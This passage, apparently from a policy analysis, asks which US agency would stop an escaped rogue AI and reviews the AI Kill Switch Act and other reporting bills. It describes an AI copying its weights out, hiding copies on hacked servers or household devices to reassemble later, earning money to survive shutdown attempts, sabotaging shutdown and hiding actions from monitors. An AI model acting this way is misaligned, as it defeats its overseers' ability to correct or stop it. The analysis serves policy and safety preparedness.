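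Cyber Command could delete the copies remotely if the president ordered it. In 2018, Congress approved such operations in advance, but only against attacks by Russia, China, North Korea and Iran. For a rogue AI, the president would have to rely on more general military powers. Deleting files from a Dutch company's server without asking would offend an ally, and doing the same in Russia could look like an attack.

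Gruetzemacher concludes that no country could manage a widespread, deeply embedded AI without cooperating with other countries or violating their sovereignty. He also warns that an AI could survive after its copies are stopped. It could split its weights among many household devices, along with a small program that reassembles them once the authorities relax. The FBI has faced a milder version of this problem with the routers that Volt Typhoon had hijacked.

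There is a duty gap here too. Under Directive 41, the FBI formally takes charge only of "significant" cyber incidents, and a few dozen copies that pay for most of their servers may do very little harm. Stix and colleagues sort losses of control into three degrees: "deviation", "bounded" and "strict", the last meaning human extinction. A deviation causes some harm, but less than the economic threshold that the Department of Homeland Security and other agencies use to identify national-level events. The early spread of a rogue AI would probably count as a deviation, so it would get the least official attention when there were fewest copies to find.

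Officials also lack clear thresholds for when an AI loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response, according to *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 study for RAND by Somani, Friedman and colleagues.

### Lawful work and human helpers

Suppose the copies now abandon the hacked machines and pay for everything from their earnings. Writing software for customers and renting servers are both legal. Some customers might complain that they thought they were hiring a person, but few will go to the police if the software works.

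The FBI could probably still open a case. The attorney general's 2008 guidelines for the bureau allow it to investigate federal crimes and threats to national security, which include terrorism, espionage, sabotage, foreign computer intrusion and any other matters the attorney general determines. The attorney general could therefore make rogue AI an FBI matter with a one-page order. The order would give the bureau a reason to investigate, though no new power to tap a line or seize a server, and it may be the easiest fix available.

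The two helpers are easier to reach than the AI because they have names and addresses, but it is less clear what they could be charged with. Prosecutors can charge a cartel's helpers with material support for terrorism because the State Department has designated the cartels as foreign terrorist organisations. The department cannot designate a program this way, because the law covers only foreign organisations.

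The best available charge may come from trade secrets law. It is a crime to knowingly possess a stolen trade secret for the profit of someone other than its owner and to the owner's harm, and a developer's unpublished weights are probably a trade secret. A helper who knew what was on the machines could therefore face prison for harming the AI company, regardless of the danger to everyone else. Even this charge would be unavailable if the developer had published the weights for anyone to download.

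Money may leave the best trail. American banks must check who their customers are and report suspicious transactions to the Treasury, and these reports might be how officials first notice the helpers. But banks file more than four million of them a year, and an account that receives payments for software and spends the money on servers looks like a small software business.

The Treasury's power to sanction software is also limited. In 2022 it sanctioned Tornado Cash, a program that mixes cryptocurrency payments to hide their origin. A federal appeals court ruled in November 2024 that the Treasury had exceeded its authority. Parts of the program ran automatically and nobody could alter or control them, so the court held that they were not the "property" of any foreign person or organisation. Rogue copies with no owner would raise the same question. Prosecutors can seize money without charging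 anybody, by suing the money itself, but they have to connect it to a crime. In the invented case, they could try to trace the money to the stolen card.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would change

Two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill to give one department the power to order a shutdown. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) has four main parts:

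- Companies must keep the technical ability to cut off users and shut their models down.
- They must report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning of it.
- After such an incident, the department, acting through CISA, may order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. It must first consult the Commerce Department and the intelligence director.
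- A company that defies an order risks a fine of up to $20 million a day.

Under the bill, a covered incident can be sabotage of a shutdown instruction, or unintended conduct that kills ten people or does $100 million of damage. It can also be a model hiding its actions from a monitor, or a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. This last definition is the bill's most useful feature because it does not require a crime, so it would cover copies that sold software lawfully in Brazil.

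The bill works best on the developer's own machines, but it has a gap even there, because it covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system or provoking it to misbehave to find its faults. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as an answer to the Hugging Face break-in, which began as a structured test of hacking ability. The department's lawyers could say that the agents left the test when they reached the open internet, since the bill limits red-teaming to "a controlled environment". The company's lawyers could say that the test was still running and that "other structured testing" has no such limit. Adding a sentence that ends the exclusion once a model gets out of its test environment would settle the matter.

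The order also has to go to a covered company, meaning one that runs the technology, offers it to others and, with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The developer in the invented case would probably qualify. The hosting company in Ohio, which sells server space, would not. Homeland Security could subpoena its records but could not order it to shut down the machine. The bill would not cover an AI company with nothing yet on sale, even if it had billions in investment and the most capable model in the country. CISA would have to update the definitions every year, so it could change the threshold by rule.

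Once copies are running abroad, there is no company that an agency could order to shut them down. The developer could not do it, but it could hand over the weights and records that the bill requires it to preserve, which might help investigators to recognise a copy.

Two other weaknesses apply at every stage. Homeland Security "may" issue an order but never has to, so the bill fills a gap in the department's authority without giving it a duty to act. The work would also fall to CISA, which is understaffed. The bill gives CISA 90 days to write the main rules, though the agency has been working on its cyber incident reporting rule since 2022.

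The fine would also hurt smaller companies much more than larger ones. A firm that only just meets the revenue test earns about $1.4 million a day from its AI, so a fine of $20 million a day would quickly ruin it. A firm earning $50 billion a year would lose about a seventh of its daily revenue and might decide it could afford to argue for a while.

Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill has not passed. In late November Lieu, newly chosen to chair the House Democratic caucus, wanted a vote before the new Congress meets in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

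### Other bills, and laws already in force

A competing bill that Moran had introduced a month earlier, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would send the reports to the Commerce Department instead. Developers would have to report within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that a model had tried to evade human control or gain unauthorised access. Commerce would set a shorter deadline for anything that posed an imminent danger. If Congress passed both bills, a company whose model had escaped would have to report it to both departments, on different timetables.

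The reporting bill handles tests better. It excludes behaviour that appeared only because an evaluation was designed to provoke it, provided the model was not in public use and would not be expected to behave that way if it were. A break-in at another company during a test would be much harder to exclude. Developers would also have to report some near misses, where only luck prevented serious harm.

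Its weak point is that Commerce "may" share the report with intelligence and law enforcement agencies but does not have to, which could recreate the information gap of January 2000 in a new department. No agency could use the report to regulate the developer or as evidence against it, a protection meant to encourage honesty. Agencies could still use the report to respond to a danger, and prosecutors could build a case from other evidence.

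These limits could grow in practice, as the wall did. An FBI office that hoped to prosecute might decide not to open the report, even though the bill would not require this, because a defence lawyer could later claim that the report had contaminated the investigation.

| Measure | Who hears of an incident | Power to stop the model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security, within 15 days | Order to the company | Introduced in July; sponsor wants a vote by January |
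| AI Incident Reporting Act | Commerce, within 7 days | None | With a House committee since June |
| California's SB 53 | State emergency office, within 15 days | None | In force since January |
| New York's RAISE Act | State authorities, within 72 hours | None | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | European Commission's AI Office | Commission can require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model | Reporting duty since August 2025 |

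LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) records the reporting bill's referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 25 June and no amendments since.

The European rules are the broadest in the table. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents without undue delay, and a voluntary code of practice sets the deadlines. A company that follows the code has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying its own weights out. Under the code, developers must also assess and reduce the risk of loss of control, as Stix and colleagues point out. But the Commission's orders go to the provider, so for copies in Brazil or Russia it would be in the same position as Homeland Security. In Britain, a shutdown power has been proposed through an amendment.

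Other American proposals would divide the work among more agencies. A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, also described by Stix and colleagues, would have the Energy Department assess the likelihood of loss of control. A House subcommittee wants a separate reporting programme inside the Pentagon, according to Mondaq's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD*. Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) aims to improve the tracking of AI security and safety incidents. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would also override state AI laws. If the final text cancelled California's reporting duty before a federal one was working, nobody in government would have a legal right to be told about the hidden copies.

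None of these proposals has got far. In September Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, counted three Senate bills and no timetable for voting on them. *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, which any one senator can stop, and the Senate blocked it. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, saw essentially no chance of any AI law before the midterm elections, which proved correct for these bills.

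### Whom the preparedness studies would put in charge

Researchers who study AI emergencies agree more about what governments should prepare than about who should lead.

In 2024, Wasil and colleagues proposed an AI emergency preparedness unit, modelled on the White House office for pandemics, that would forecast dangerous capabilities, write response plans and alert the president in a crisis. They also asked for resident inspectors inside AI companies, a hotline with trained staff and a clearer division of duties among existing agencies. Some of these proposals relied on President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which required developers to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

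In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security, Egan, Michaels and Withers preferred to build on existing institutions. They would make CAISI the lead agency for AI risks and fund it adequately. A working group under the White House science office and the National Security Council would coordinate national security policy, and CISA would update its incident response playbooks with help from AI companies.

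The report's choice of CAISI makes sense for understanding a model, since its staff test models. CAISI is less suited to an emergency because it is small and has no power to search a server or arrest people who help the AI, and the report lists its recommended role under "situational awareness". The working group would also have two leaders, which worked badly in the United States when Customs and the Coast Guard shared responsibility for stopping smuggling by air. The White House sidelined CAISI six months after the report appeared.

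Somani and colleagues name no lead agency in the summary of their study. They ask governments to agree on a definition of loss of control, consider mandatory reporting and protect whistleblowers, and they ask developers to write and rehearse escalation procedures. Without a shared definition, officials could not say when a lead agency's responsibility had begun, so governments need to agree on one before they choose a lead agency, or at least at the same time.

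For Gruetzemacher, the right decision-maker depends on how far the emergency has gone. He sorts responses into three classes:

- Class 0 needs no serious restriction of infrastructure. At most, somebody closes a single data centre, and a developer can often do that alone.
- Class 1 involves shutting down groups of data centres or parts of the internet.
- Class 2 means switching off power or other critical systems over a wide area, with catastrophic side effects. He reserves it for cases where humanity is about to lose control for good, and for the highest political authority.

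He also distinguishes accidents from deliberate resistance by an AI. When several AI systems accidentally spiral out of control, automatic circuit breakers can disconnect them, much as stock exchanges halt trading after a sudden fall. Stopping an AI that deliberately resists requires step-by-step escalation, with authorisation at the national security level. The framework does not assign these steps to particular agencies.

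He suggests escalating to a class of response only when the damage from the AI is about as great as the damage the response would do. This protects the public from a panicked shutdown of the internet. In the invented case, though, the copies do little damage while they are in Ohio and might do a great deal later. His matrix of scenarios includes a short "self-exfiltration window" when an escaped AI still depends on machines that investigators can identify. A rule based on damage so far would give officials too little reason to act in that window, so they would also have to count the damage they expect.

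### Arguments against naming one owner

Ordinary cybercrime powers are largely enough for the servers in Ohio. Police have dealt with self-copying programs since Robert Morris's in 1988, and the FBI has used warrants to delete hackers' code from servers and routers it does not own. An AI also needs expensive computers, so it depends on companies that can close its account. Ordinary powers are less adequate for copies abroad, and hardly adequate at all for an AI that earns money lawfully. The FBI's removals also took weeks or months to arrange, even though the code did not try to evade its agents.

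The White House has defended spreading the work among departments, and Landau's argument for redundancy partly supports this, since a bank or the NSA might notice something the FBI missed. But the organizations that watch for a rogue AI don't all need to share the duty to respond. In Diekmann's model, agencies are most likely to leave a threat to one another when responding seems like a lot of trouble for little benefit, as it does when the AI has only a few copies on rented servers. If one agency is named to respond, it has no reason to wait for the others, which can keep watching.

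The most serious objection is that the owner could abuse its power. *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (Charles, 2026), an opinion piece, attacks the AI Kill Switch Act on these grounds, and the bill's wording gives the argument some support. Almost any odd behaviour could be described as pursuit of an unintended goal, and the bill sets no minimum harm for a loss-of-control scenario. A company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but must obey in the meantime, and the appeal fails if officials do not answer within five days. The company can then go to a federal appeals court, but that may take weeks, and an administration that disliked the company could do it a lot of damage in that time.

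Supporters can reply that the government already has a cruder version of this power. In June 2026, the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models. The controls applied only to foreigners, but the company could not check its users' nationality and had to cut everyone off, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* explains. The bill at least requires a proportionate order, a report to Congress and a route to a court. However, it also leaves the old power in place, which weakens the supporters' reply.

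Some of the danger comes from giving one agency both the duty to find and remove stray copies of an AI and the power to shut down an operating company's product. An agency can have that duty without that power. A search warrant would be enough for the copies in Ohio, and the only customer affected would be the one using a stolen card. Shutting down a public model could cut off millions of people, so Congress could require a judge's approval within hours, as it does for emergency wiretaps.
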